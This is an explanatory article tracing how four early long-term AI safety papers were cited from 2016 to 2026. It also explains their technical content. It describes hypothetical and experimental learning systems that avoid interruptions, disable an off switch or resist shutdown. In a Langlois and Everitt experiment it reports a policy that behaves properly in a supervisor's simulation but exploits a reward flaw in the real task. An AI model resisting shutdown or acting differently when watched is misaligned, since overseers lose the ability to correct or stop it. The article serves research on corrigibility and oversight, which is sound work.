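# How the first AI safety papers at major AI conferences were cited, 2016–2026

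## The four papers and the problems they addressed

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm that their makers did not intend. Some of it deals with systems already in use, while research on long-term safety deals with systems that may one day match or surpass human abilities, and with the worry that they could pursue the wrong goals and resist attempts to stop them. Until the mid-2010s, most writing on long-term safety appeared in books, institute reports and papers at small specialist meetings. Between June 2016 and December 2017, four papers on long-term safety appeared in the main programmes of general AI conferences, where most of the audience worked on other topics.

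### A cleaning robot and its off switch

The four papers share a vocabulary from reinforcement learning, a way of training a system by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. For example, the designers of a robot that vacuums an office might write a rule that gives it one point for every patch of dirt it picks up. This rule is the reward function, and the designers write it instead of programming the robot's movements. At first the robot moves more or less at random. The training procedure then makes the movements that earned points more likely, and after many rounds the robot has a settled way of choosing its next action from what its sensors register. The robot's rule for choosing actions is its policy, which training changes while the reward function stays the same.

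A reward function is easy to get wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) borrows an example from a standard AI textbook, in which designers reward a vacuum robot for the act of cleaning up dirt. The robot's best policy is then to endlessly dump the dirt out and clean it up again. The fault is in the reward the designers defined, not in the training.

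An owner who found a simple robot doing this could stop it by switching it off. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) argued that this might not work with a much more capable machine. A robot that is off collects no points, so even without any fear of death, it will usually score better by staying on than by letting the owner reach the switch. An ordinary vacuum robot cannot act on this incentive because it doesn't know what a switch is, but a robot that can plan and reason about people might disable the switch, talk the owner out of pressing it, or build a second robot without one.

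Corrigibility is a system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Soares and colleagues set several conditions for it. A corrigible cleaning robot would tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to stop it or rewrite its goals, and it would not deceive its owner to avoid them. If its off switch broke, the robot would tend to repair it or at least report the fault. Any machine it built would also have to be corrigible. None of the designs they examined met all the conditions, and they left the problem open.

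### Four papers in eighteen months

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute asked how people can repeatedly interrupt a reinforcement learning system without teaching it to avoid or seek interruptions. If an owner stops a cleaning robot whenever it nears the stairs, the robot collects little reward there, and ordinary learning may teach it to avoid that part of the floor permanently. Their main result was a formal definition of safe interruptibility, with proofs that some standard learning algorithms already meet it and that others do so after a small change. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation with which Armstrong was also affiliated, announced the work on 1 June 2016 in *New paper safely interruptible agents*. The paper appeared at the Conference on Uncertainty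 in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), which met in Jersey City from 25 to 29 June.

The dirt-dumping robot comes from the paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a robot watches a person and infers a reward function that describes what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked how a person and a robot should both behave when the robot's job is to serve the person's goals and only the person knows what those goals are. They modelled this as a game in which both players receive the same reward, and proved that a person who does the task as well as possible does not, in general, teach the robot best. Later writers call such a setting an assistance game. The manuscript was public in June 2016, and the paper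 appeared that December in Barcelona at the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (then NIPS, now NeurIPS).

In *The Off-Switch Game*, the same four researchers (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asked whether a robot that can disable its own off switch has any reason to leave it working. They concluded that it does if it is uncertain what the person wants and treats the person's use of the switch as evidence about that, provided that the person's decisions are good enough. For example, a cleaning robot that cannot tell whether the papers on the floor are rubbish can learn something when its owner reaches for the switch. The manuscript dates from 2016, and the paper appeared at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Melbourne in August 2017.

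*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Tom Brown, Miljan Martic, Shane Legg and Dario Amodei, appeared at NIPS in December 2017. Christiano and colleagues addressed tasks, such as cleaning a table, for which people can recognise the behaviour they want but nobody can write down a good reward function. In their method, a person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. The training procedure uses many such choices to fit a reward model, a network that predicts which behaviour people prefer, and the system trains on those predictions instead of a hand-written reward. They showed that simulated robots and game-playing systems could learn complex behaviour this way while people judged only a small fraction of what the systems did. The general approach is now called reinforcement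 learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### What main-track acceptance meant

In computer science, conference papers have much of the standing that journal articles have in many other sciences. A conference's main track is its central, peer-reviewed programme, and the papers in it make up the published proceedings. Workshops are side meetings, each on a single topic. Their organisers usually review papers more lightly, and most attendees already care about the topic. Soares and colleagues presented *Corrigibility* at a workshop attached to the AAAI conference in Austin in January 2015.

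NIPS 2016, which accepted the CIRL paper, is the best documented of the conferences. *The review process for NIPS 2016*, by the conference's programme chairs and their team (von Luxburg, Guyon and colleagues, 2016), reports 2,406 submissions, of which 568 were accepted, a little under one in four. Each submission received about six reviews. According to Shah, Tabibian and colleagues (2017), in *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process*, authors and reviewers did not know each other's names. The senior researcher in charge of a submission chose one reviewer, and software assigned the others by comparing the paper's text and subject with each reviewer's work and stated interests. Reviewers scored each paper on technical quality, novelty, potential impact or usefulness, and clarity.

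NIPS matched papers to reviewers by subject, using 62 areas that included reinforcement learning algorithms, ranking and preference learning, game theory, and robotics, but not AI safety. A safety paper therefore had to be submitted under another subject, and its reviewers were probably specialists in that subject with no particular interest in long-term risk. The chairs compared submitted with accepted papers and saw no systematic bias for or against any area, but their comparison cannot show how safety papers fared because safety was not one of the areas.

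IJCAI handled the off-switch paper in much the same way. The proceedings list *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) under "Main track" with three keywords from the study of agents and multi-agent systems: agent theories, coordination and cooperation, and cooperative games. Less is on record about the review at UAI. Oxford's repository lists *Safely interruptible agents* (2016) as peer reviewed and accepted on 6 May 2016. When Armstrong's employer, the Future of Humanity Institute (2016), announced the paper, it called UAI one of the most prestigious conferences in machine learning. The institute was promoting its own researcher, so it was not a neutral judge of the venue, but the remark suggests that it valued the acceptance highly.

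Main-track papers were still the minority among safety papers. Krakovna (2016), in *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, picked out six papers from that year's meeting as relevant to long-term safety. Four were in workshops, including one on the off-switch game by Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell and Russell, and one by Armstrong and Leike on systems that learn their reward function while acting on it. The two in the main conference were the CIRL paper and a paper by Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause on letting a system explore without ending up in situations it cannot get out of. Krakovna also mentions a second safety-related paper at UAI that summer, on agents learning to predict one another. The four papers are therefore "first" only in a loose sense, as part of a first wave that included other papers.

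Acceptance did not guarantee that many outsiders would read the papers. Krakovna put attendance at NIPS 2016 at almost 6,000, while Shah and colleagues put it at 8,000. Either figure is far more than a workshop draws, but the conference had 568 accepted papers competing for attention, and only about 45 of them were given talks. The rest were presented as posters. Acceptance did give the papers a permanent place in proceedings that researchers in neighbouring subjects search and cite. Someone working on household robots could find the CIRL paper there and use it as a contribution to robot learning, without holding any opinion on whether future machines will resist shutdown.

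### Corrigibility, goals and judgements

The interruptibility paper and the off-switch paper are about corrigibility. Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, treats interruptibility as a subproblem of corrigibility, as it arises in machine learning, in his wiki entry *Interruptibility* (2017). In the off-switch paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss both *Corrigibility* and the interruptibility paper under the heading "Corrigible Systems", and they call Orseau and Armstrong's results complementary to their own. In terms of the cleaning robot, Orseau and Armstrong wanted it to keep learning its task as though past shutdowns had never happened, while Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted to know when a robot that foresees a possible shutdown would do best to allow it.

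The preference paper is about training from human judgements and does not involve off switches. Christiano and colleagues still connect their work to safety. They write that simple reward functions often produce behaviour that satisfies the function but not the person, and that this difficulty underlies recent concern about misalignment, or a mismatch between people's values and a system's objectives. Their method also allows a kind of correction, because a person who sees the robot dumping dirt can mark that clip as the worse one, and the reward model will shift. But the system cannot interfere with the person's choice, so the question of whether it would resist does not arise.

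The papers do not divide neatly into corrigibility and preference learning, because the CIRL paper is connected to both. It is about how a machine learns a person's goals. It does not analyze off switches or use the word "corrigibility", and it comes closest to the subject in an opening quotation from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 about machines whose operation people cannot effectively interfere with. The off-switch paper connected CIRL to shutdown by modeling the shutdown problem as a CIRL game, and it concludes that such games lead naturally to corrigible incentives. In the preference paper, Christiano and colleagues remark that their method could count as a specific instance of the CIRL framework, one in which the person may act only by stating preferences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, covers both CIRL and learning from human preferences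 under reward learning.

Corrigibility is best seen as one application of CIRL, and a contested one. Soares and colleagues had already considered in 2015 whether uncertainty about its own goals would make a system corrigible, and judged that it would not. Suppose the designers tell a system to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to find out what satisfies them. The system may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still be expected to resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it has no doubt that inner satisfaction is the right goal.

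The papers can also be grouped differently, by whether the designers have a correct reward function. In the interruptibility paper, Orseau and Armstrong assume that they do, and are concerned only that interruptions will distort what the system learns from it. The off-switch, CIRL and preference papers address cases where the designers cannot write the correct function down.

The researchers, like their subjects, were closely connected. Armstrong was a co-author of *Corrigibility* before he wrote the interruptibility paper with Orseau. Orseau and Krakovna both read drafts of the preference paper and are thanked in it. Leike, the preference paper's second author, had written a NIPS 2016 workshop paper with Armstrong. Abbeel, who worked on both Berkeley papers, listed OpenAI among his affiliations on the off-switch paper. The interruptibility, CIRL and preference papers all cite *Superintelligence*,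 the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of machines more capable than people.

The preference paper went on to gather far more citations than any of the other three, though a reader in December 2017 would have had little reason to expect such a large difference. All four papers came from overlapping circles of researchers and appeared within about 18 months of one another. Why did their citation counts differ so much?

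## How often each paper has been cited

By June 2026 the preference paper had about 4,800 citations. The CIRL paper had about 720 and the off-switch paper about 180. Searches turned up no count for the interruptibility paper.

These figures come from a citation index, a database such as Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar or OpenAlex. The index's software tries to match each entry in the reference lists it finds to a record of a known work. A paper's citation count is the number of works with a reference matched to its record. The indexes collect different works and match references differently, so the same paper can have different counts on the same day.

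The counts below are second-hand, copied from two websites. Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, has pages on three of the papers. Its page on the off-switch paper by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) lists 183 citations, four of them marked "influential". The page does not name the citation index it used, but it is probably Semantic Scholar, which automatically applies that label when the citing paper appears to build on the cited one. Emergent Mind, a site that summarises AI papers, gives lower counts for the preference and CIRL papers, from some earlier date.

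| Paper | Longterm Wiki (probably from Semantic Scholar) | Of these, influential | Date of the stored page | Emergent Mind (index and date unknown) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference paper | 4,803 | 573 | June 2026 | 2,617 |
| CIRL paper | 724 | 43 | June 2026 | 615 |
| Off-switch paper | 183 | 4 | 5 April 2026 | none found |
| Interruptibility paper | none found | none found | – | none found |

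The dates are those of the stored pages, and the counts may be somewhat older. A few months make little difference to the off-switch paper's count, because it has gained fewer than two citations a month on average.

The preference paper's count of 4,803 citations needs more caution because Longterm Wiki lists the wrong authors for the paper, so the count could conceivably belong to another one. The site's page on the off-switch paper also has two errors, both in the commentary. The description adds Smitha Milli as an author, but she wrote a different paper on the off-switch game. The summary says that an uncertain machine is indifferent to shutdown, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that such a machine has an incentive to keep its off switch working. The page's author list is correct, as are the details taken from the paper's own record. If the preference paper's page has the same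 kind of error, its count is probably sound.

Two other figures make a count in the thousands believable. Emergent Mind's earlier total was 2,617, and Paper Digest's *Certificate of Recognition* (2026) ranks the paper by Christiano and colleagues 15th among the most influential papers of NIPS 2017. That is in the top 3% if the 2017 programme was at least as large as the previous year's 568 papers. Paper Digest, a literature-tracking service, bases the ranking on citations in research papers and granted patents. Neither figure confirms the exact count, so the evidence allows nothing more precise than "about 4,800".

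### The size of the gap

The preference paper has about 6.6 times as many citations as the CIRL paper and 26 times as many as the off-switch paper. The CIRL paper has about four times as many as the off-switch paper, although the same four people wrote both.

The preference paper is the youngest of the three, so age does not explain these differences. Since the month each manuscript became public, the preference paper has averaged about 530 citations a year, the CIRL paper about 72, and the off-switch paper about 20.

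The gap also seems to have widened. The preference paper had 4.3 times as many citations as the CIRL paper in Emergent Mind's copy, and 6.6 times as many in Longterm Wiki's later copy. Between the two copies, the preference paper gained 2,186 citations (84%) and the CIRL paper gained 109 (18%).

The two growth rates are reliable only if both sites copied their counts from the same index. If the index Emergent Mind used missed a tenth of the citations Semantic Scholar would have found, the comparable earlier counts would be about 2,908 for the preference paper and 683 for the CIRL paper, and their growth would be 65% and 6%. The preference paper's earlier count would still be 4.3 times the CIRL paper's, because the same shortfall affects both.

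The conclusion that the gap widened is therefore safer than either growth rate. The lead could already have been 6.6 to one only if Emergent Mind's index had missed more than a third of the preference paper's citations and none of the CIRL paper's, which is possible but unlikely.

Emergent Mind's two totals are undated, so the increase between them can't be converted into a yearly rate. They also don't show whether the first 2,617 citations accumulated steadily from 2017 or mostly came late in the period. Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex can all break a paper's citations down by year, which would show the timing, but searches found no yearly counts for any of the four papers.

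### Citations that build on a paper

Most citations are brief. A paper on household robots might mention the preference paper once, in a sentence listing a dozen earlier works on human feedback. Another might report training a robot with Christiano and colleagues' method, describe the method at length and compare the results with theirs. Each adds one to the citation count, but Semantic Scholar is likely to label only the second as influential.

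About 12% of the preference paper's citations are labeled influential, compared with 6% of the CIRL paper's and 2% of the off-switch paper's. The preference paper therefore has a larger lead in influential citations than in total citations. It has 13 times as many influential citations as the CIRL paper and more than 140 times as many as the off-switch paper.

The off-switch paper's share is based on only four citations. If the software had missed seven others that should have had the label, the correct share would be 6%, the same as the CIRL paper's.

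Software may also recognise the use of a method more easily than engagement with an argument. A philosopher who spends ten pages disputing the claim that uncertainty makes a machine leave its off switch alone has engaged with the off-switch paper as closely as the robot builders did with the preference paper, but reuses no algorithm and compares no results. The low share is therefore weak evidence that people cite the off-switch paper only in passing. The preference paper's 573 influential citations are better evidence, because they suggest that several hundred works made substantial use of it.

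### Counts from before ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in November 2022. A citation count from before that date would help show how much of the gap already existed. The best source for one is the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, which Riedel and Deibel made public in December 2020. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, meaning AI with very large effects on society. Riedel and Deibel wanted to help donors compare safety organisations by their research, and to give later reviewers a bibliography to start from.

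Riedel and Deibel aimed to include nearly all the formal research that safety-focused organisations had produced since 2016, which came to about 360 items. They also included about 570 other items, including older papers, blog posts and work from elsewhere, but covered these categories less completely. They took almost all the citation counts from Google Scholar, using a plug-in for the reference manager Zotero. Their post shows the most-cited papers of each year as images and links to a spreadsheet of the individual counts.

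The database does not show how many citations each paper received per year, because the plug-in collected only each paper's total on the day of the search. Riedel and Deibel gave this as a reason for not charting citations by year. They pointed out that recent papers would look weak in such a chart only because they had less time to gather citations.

The earlier totals come from Google Scholar and the 2026 counts from Semantic Scholar, so they aren't directly comparable. Google Scholar generally finds more citations, partly because it includes more theses, reports and other informal documents. Subtracting a paper's 2020 Google Scholar total from its 2026 Semantic Scholar total would therefore probably underestimate how many citations it had gained. A sound comparison needs Google Scholar totals for both years.

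Riedel and Deibel warn that "at best, citations are a measure of the amount of discussion about a paper." They consider this a poor guide to importance, just as the most discussed subjects on Twitter are seldom the most important. They also note that papers on the border of long-term safety, such as work connected with self-driving cars, can dominate a ranking because they have wider audiences. Readers therefore have to judge how much a paper is about long-term safety before they can interpret its rank.

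That warning applies to the preference paper, which has more citations than safety researchers alone could have produced. Riedel and Deibel recorded 92 formal papers on technical safety from 2019 and 82 from 2020, across all organisations. They certainly missed some, particularly from 2020, but the preference paper's average of 530 citations a year is nearly six times the 2019 figure. The CIRL and off-switch papers each average fewer than 82 citations a year.

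The field has grown since then. The LessWrong post *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a newer database of nearly 4,000 papers. Its author started with about 350 safety papers and gathered roughly 8,000 works that cited at least three of them. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, then read the roughly 3,000 it had confidently classified as safety research. Even if every paper now in the database cited the preference paper, about 800 of its 4,803 citations would come from outside the database. The true number is probably much higher, since it is unlikely that every safety paper cites it.

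Growth in safety research should also have raised the other papers' citation counts. The CIRL paper's count rose 18% between the two copies, which suggests that any such effect was modest, at least over that unknown period.

### Split records and missing works

An index can undercount a paper that exists in several versions. The off-switch paper has at least three. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues posted it in November 2016 on arXiv, the server where most AI researchers share manuscripts, and revised it twice the following year. They also presented it in February 2017 at a workshop on AI, ethics and society in San Francisco, six months before the IJCAI version appeared. Later researchers may cite any of these versions, and unless the index combines their citations, anyone who looks up a single record sees only part of the total.

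Longterm Wiki lists 183 citations for the arXiv version of the paper. The site appears to overlook the later publication at IJCAI, because it rates the paper's credibility three out of five, explaining that arXiv is less rigorous than a peer-reviewed venue. The count may include citations of the IJCAI version if Semantic Scholar merged the two records, but the page doesn't show whether it did.

The preference paper could have the same problem, since its conference record is also separate from its arXiv manuscript. Christiano and colleagues posted the manuscript in June 2017 and were still revising it in February 2023, more than five years after the conference.

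A paper can also be credited with another paper's citations. Riedel and Deibel noticed that their plug-in had confused two publications in a couple of cases, and they replaced those counts by hand. They do not report checking every entry, so other mix-ups may remain.

Multiple versions also make a paper's age ambiguous. Riedel and Deibel dated a manuscript from its first appearance, but switched to the publication date once a journal or conference published it. Their example is *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper on decision theory by Levinstein and Soares that had been available since at least 2017 and was published in 2020. In a list of 2020 papers, it had about three extra years to collect citations. The effect on the four safety papers is much smaller. The off-switch paper had the longest gap between first appearance and publication, about nine months, which matters little over a decade.

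Online forums are a larger omission. Much of the discussion of long-term safety happens on LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum. Posts from these three sites were 161 of the 358 web items in Riedel and Deibel's database. Google Scholar does not track citations of such posts, and a post that discusses one of the four papers normally adds nothing to that paper's count. Some research is never published. By 2020 MIRI, which had helped start the research on corrigibility, no longer published its research by default.

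These gaps probably lower the citation counts of the interruptibility and off-switch papers most, because corrigibility is a popular subject on the forums. People who use the preference paper's method in experiments are more likely to publish their results at conferences, which the indexes cover.

Missing citations, such as those in split records and forum posts, may change the ratios but are very unlikely to account for the whole gap. To match the preference paper, the off-switch paper would need another 4,620 citations, about 25 times the number Longterm Wiki reports for it. The CIRL paper would need another 4,079, more than five times its reported number. Even if the off-switch paper's true count were three times the reported one, it would still be lower than the CIRL paper's, and the preference paper would have almost nine times as many citations.

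The choice of index can matter far more for a researcher's citation count than for a paper's. Rankless' profile of Jan Leike, the preference paper's second author, uses OpenAlex data and lists 7,200 total citations for 70 papers, but only 35 "indexed" citations for 12 papers. Rankless counts a citation as indexed only when the citing paper is in its database and has itself been cited. That rule excludes recent papers that nobody has cited yet, but it can hardly explain the whole difference.

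More likely, the preference paper is missing from the set of 12. Its citations would otherwise have pushed the number far above 35, and none of Leike's five co-authors on it is among the collaborators listed in the profile. Rankless warns that OpenAlex has incomplete records and sometimes mixes up authors, and either fault could have caused the omission. A reader who saw only the smaller number would conclude that Leike's work had attracted almost no attention.

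The interruptibility paper by Orseau and Armstrong is the hardest of the four to count citations for. It is available from the UAI conference, the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI, but it appears never to have been on arXiv. That may be why it has no count on Longterm Wiki or Emergent Mind, if both sites rely on arXiv records. Databases of safety research built by following citations could have the same gap. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* says that it underrepresents work without an arXiv version.

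In September 2025, Rankless listed 265 indexed citations across 17 papers for Laurent Orseau, who co-wrote the interruptibility paper. His page does not show whether that paper was among the 17, so the total cannot serve even as an upper limit on the paper's citations. Leike's profile omits his best-known paper, which makes its citation total badly misleading.

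## Safely Interruptible Agents: wide press coverage and a small theoretical following

Newspapers and technology sites covered "Safely Interruptible Agents" widely in June 2016, mostly as the invention of an emergency stop button. For researchers, the paper offered a definition of safe interruptibility and proofs about which learning algorithms satisfy it. Without a citation count, the best evidence of its influence is the work that refers to it.

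### What Orseau and Armstrong proved

Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so the trip earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns only 0.5 points on average, which gives the robot a reason to stay in and sort. By protecting the robot from the rain, the person has accidentally taught it to neglect the more important job of carrying boxes in.

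To fix this, Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's policy rather than as an event in the warehouse. The designers decide when an interruption applies, what the robot does instead (such as stopping or stepping back from a cliff), and how likely it is to obey. An algorithm is safely interruptible if, for any timing and any substitute behaviour, the probability of obeying can rise towards 1 while the robot still learns a policy as good as the best one for a world without interruptions.

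The probability has to start below 1 because a robot that always obeys may never find out what lies beyond the point where people stop it. This is awkward for a safety mechanism, since under one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient, with its adjustable constant set to 1, the robot would still ignore about 7% of stop commands after a million steps. A smaller constant makes the robot more obedient but slows its exploration. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the probability could rise faster.

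### Why Q-learning and Sarsa differ

Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for reaching a loading bay through a short corridor and 6 for taking a longer route. A supervisor stops half of its corridor trips at the midpoint and sends the robot home with no points.

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Each keeps a table that estimates, for every action in every place, how many points the robot will collect from then on. After each step, the algorithm corrects its estimate for the action the robot has just taken:

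new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × value of the next action − old estimate)

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The discount factor γ makes later points count for less, but in this example it is 1, so it has no effect. The two algorithms differ only in which next action they use.

Q-learning values an action using the best action available next, whatever the robot actually does next. At the midpoint of the corridor, carrying on is worth 10 and turning back is worth 0, so Q-learning values entering the corridor at 10, even on trips when the supervisor sends the robot home. The robot keeps choosing the corridor, and the supervisor can keep stopping it there.

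Sarsa updates its estimates using the action the robot actually takes next. The robot carries on in half the trips, which is worth 10, and turns back in the other half, which is worth 0, so the estimate for entering the corridor settles at about 5. The long way round is worth 6, so the robot learns to take it and avoid interruptions, even though it has no model of the supervisor.

Orseau and Armstrong use a similar but smaller example to prove that Sarsa fails. A route worth 2 without interruptions is worth at most 1.75 with frequent ones, so Sarsa settles on an alternative worth 1.8, and further training never removes the shortfall of 0.2. Their repaired version, Safe Sarsa, changes one term in the update to use an action drawn from the robot's own policy, which is what the robot would have done if nobody had intervened. In the corridor, the robot would almost always have carried on, so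 the estimate returns to about 10.

Researchers call Q-learning "off-policy" because it can learn the best policy while the robot follows a different one. Sarsa is "on-policy" because it learns the value of the policy the robot is following, including any interruptions. The proofs for both algorithms assume a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and a robot that never stops trying any action.

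Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result for an idealised agent that learns to behave well in any deterministic world a computer could simulate, though no computer could run the agent itself. They offer this result as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown. In its announcement, MIRI compared the work with utility indifference, an earlier proposal from *Corrigibility* that is meant to make a system indifferent to changes in its goals. Interruptibility concerns changes in the system's day-to-day behaviour instead.

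### The "big red button"

In the paper's abstract, an operator may sometimes need to "press the big red button", and reporters seized on the phrase. Business Insider India published *Google has developed a 'big red button'* (2016) on 3 June, two days after MIRI's announcement. Popular Science's *Google Considers Making A "Big Red Button" To Stop Dangerous A.I* presented the research as a way to stop a robot that had gone rogue. TechRadar's *Don't panic* called it a kill switch and included a joke about a robot army marching on the world's capitals. Newsweek claimed in its headline that the button could save the world.

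Orseau was more measured, telling the BBC that "the state of our knowledge doesn't require us to be worried". The Christian Science Monitor's *How to stop robots from taking over* carried this remark, though it also used the phrase "kill switch". The Oxford Martin School's announcement, *Researchers collaborate with Google DeepMind on artificial intelligence safety* (2016), described a method for repeatedly interrupting a system without it learning about the interruptions. Among general coverage, the World Economic Forum's *What if robots decide they want to take control?* (2016) also correctly explained that the aim was to keep machines from learning to prevent people from taking control.

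Orseau and Armstrong assumed that a button already existed and asked what a learning system would learn from people pressing it. A year later, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and two colleagues at EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, criticized the press coverage in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They listed the Business Insider, Newsweek and Wired articles and called their description misleading, since installing a kill switch is "no technical challenge".

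EPFL's own publicity did not reflect the correction. EPFL EcoCloud's *Dynamic safe interruptibility a breakthrough in AI* (2017) opened with the "frightening, but highly probable" prospect of AI escaping human control. It also credited Google with thinking of a big red button in 2014, two years before the paper.

News articles increase a paper's citation count only if they lead researchers to it. The coverage may have led El Mhamdi and colleagues, who mention the coverage in their opening paragraph, to "Safely Interruptible Agents", but they would probably have found a paper by DeepMind and Oxford researchers anyway.

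### Robots that learn from each other's interruptions

El Mhamdi and colleagues extended the theory to several systems learning side by side. Their example has two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam's in front and Bob's behind. Each car earns reward for speed and incurs a small penalty for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam often brakes by hand, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car therefore learns to tailgate despite the penalty. If it snows and Adam needs to slow down, he can't do so safely.

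Giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm would not prevent this, because Bob's car learns from interruptions to Adam's. The original definition is also hard to apply when there are several learners. It compares what a system learns with the best possible policy, but each learner's best policy depends on what the others do, and most algorithms are not guaranteed to reach it.

El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore wrote a new definition, dynamic safe interruptibility, which concerns the learning process rather than its end point. It requires that every system keep trying every action indefinitely despite interruptions, and that the probability of interruption not affect what a system learns from any given step. They proved that Q-learning meets both conditions if every system can observe all the others' actions.

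If each system sees only its own actions, Q-learning fails even in a very simple game where two players earn a point whenever they choose the same option. If a person keeps forcing the second player to choose option 1, the first player learns that option 0 rarely earns a point, even though the rules have not changed. El Mhamdi and colleagues solve this by sending every player a signal when anyone is interrupted and discarding what the players experienced at those moments.

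Orseau and Armstrong warned in a footnote that deleting interrupted experience was likely to introduce a bias of its own. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that it does not when interruptions change only the players' actions, not the rules of the game. Their citation is among the most substantial, because part of their mathematics closely follows the 2016 proofs and they needed the original definition to explain what was wrong with it.

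### A test in a small grid

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), by eight DeepMind researchers, turned the definition into an experiment. It introduced a set of simple worlds, each laid out like a small chessboard and designed to expose one safety problem. Orseau, who co-wrote the interruptibility paper, was one of the eight, so the citation was partly a self-citation. Three of the others, Leike, Martic and Shane Legg, co-wrote the preference paper.

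In the off-switch world, a robot earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. The direct route passes through a cell that freezes the robot in half the attempts. A frozen robot keeps losing points until the attempt ends at step 100. The robot can also detour over a button that disables the freezing. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses this world, the direct route takes 8 steps and the detour takes 12.

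Pressing the button therefore earns 38 points every time. Leaving it alone earns 42 points or loses 100, an average of −29, so a robot that maximises its average reward will press it. Leike and colleagues wanted the robot to ignore the button, and they scored safety using only the attempts without an interruption, in which the direct route earns 4 points more. They acknowledge that this imperfectly approximates the 2016 definition and can fail if the robot knows in advance whether it will be interrupted.

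"AI Safety Gridworlds" tested two algorithms that were then recent, A2C and Rainbow. A2C, which is on-policy, learned to press the button that disabled interruptions. Rainbow, an off-policy descendant of Q-learning, did not learn to avoid interruptions, as Orseau and Armstrong's theorem predicts. This result required a small change to the code so that Rainbow learned from the move the interruption forced on the robot instead of the move the robot had chosen.

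Another of the worlds showed that an algorithm which disregards interference from its supervisors may also disregard damage to itself. In this world, a robot on its way to some gold can drink a flask of whisky for 5 extra points, after which most of its moves are random. Rainbow drank the whisky because it valued each position as though the robot could still follow its best policy from there. When Leike and colleagues gave Rainbow a Sarsa update, it learned to walk round the flask.

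### What decides whether an algorithm resists

Langlois and Everitt (2021) extended the theorem most broadly, in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. They considered any situation in which the action a system carries out can differ from the one its policy selected, whether because of a supervisor's interruption, a safety filter, a worn-out motor, or errors introduced by compressing a policy to fit on cheaper hardware. They proved that Q-learning learns the same policy as it would without these changes, provided that the system still experiences every action in every situation often enough.

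Langlois and Everitt also corrected the usual explanation, given by Leike and colleagues, that the algorithms behaved differently because of the difference between off-policy and on-policy learning. They showed that two generalisations of Sarsa behave in opposite ways even though both are on-policy. "Virtual Sarsa" updates on the next action that its own policy would choose, much as Safe Sarsa does, while "Empirical Sarsa" updates on the next action that the system carries out. They tested both on the off-switch world and a simplified whisky world, together with Q-learning and an evolution strategy, which tries out whole policies and keeps those that earn the most reward.

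| Algorithm | What it learns from | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Best next action | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Next action its policy would choose | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Next action carried out | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Total reward | Yes | No |

No algorithm behaved well in both worlds. Good behavior required taking interference into account in one world and ignoring it in the other, and each algorithm did only one of these. Langlois and Everitt say that an algorithm can behave well in both only if its designers choose which kinds of interference it should treat as part of the world.

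The evolution strategy's result bears on a question Orseau and Armstrong were unsure about in 2016, whether methods that search directly for a good policy could easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt proved that methods which only maximise total reward take interruptions into account, so unless modified, these methods give a system a reason to avoid being interrupted.

In a further experiment, a supervisor simulated each policy before letting it act, and aborted the real task if the policy exploited a flaw in the reward during the simulation. The evolution strategy found a policy that behaved properly in the simulation but exploited the flaw in the real task. Q-learning exploited the flaw in both, so the supervisor always caught it. Langlois and Everitt considered the Q-learning system arguably preferable, although it earned less reward, because it made the flaw obvious.

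This paper also had close ties to the original authors. Everitt worked at DeepMind and had helped write *AI Safety Gridworlds*, and he and Langlois thank Orseau for his feedback. Of the extensions of the theorem described here, only the one by El Mhamdi and colleagues came from researchers without such ties.

### Alternatives and criticism

Other writers took up the problem without using the theorem. Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, in *Enter the Matrix* (2017), point out that a robot can learn to defeat a stop button without knowing about it. The robot may lock a door at random and collect more reward because its operator can no longer reach the button. They propose switching the interrupted robot's inputs to a simulation, where it appears to keep working and earning reward while people deal with the real machine.

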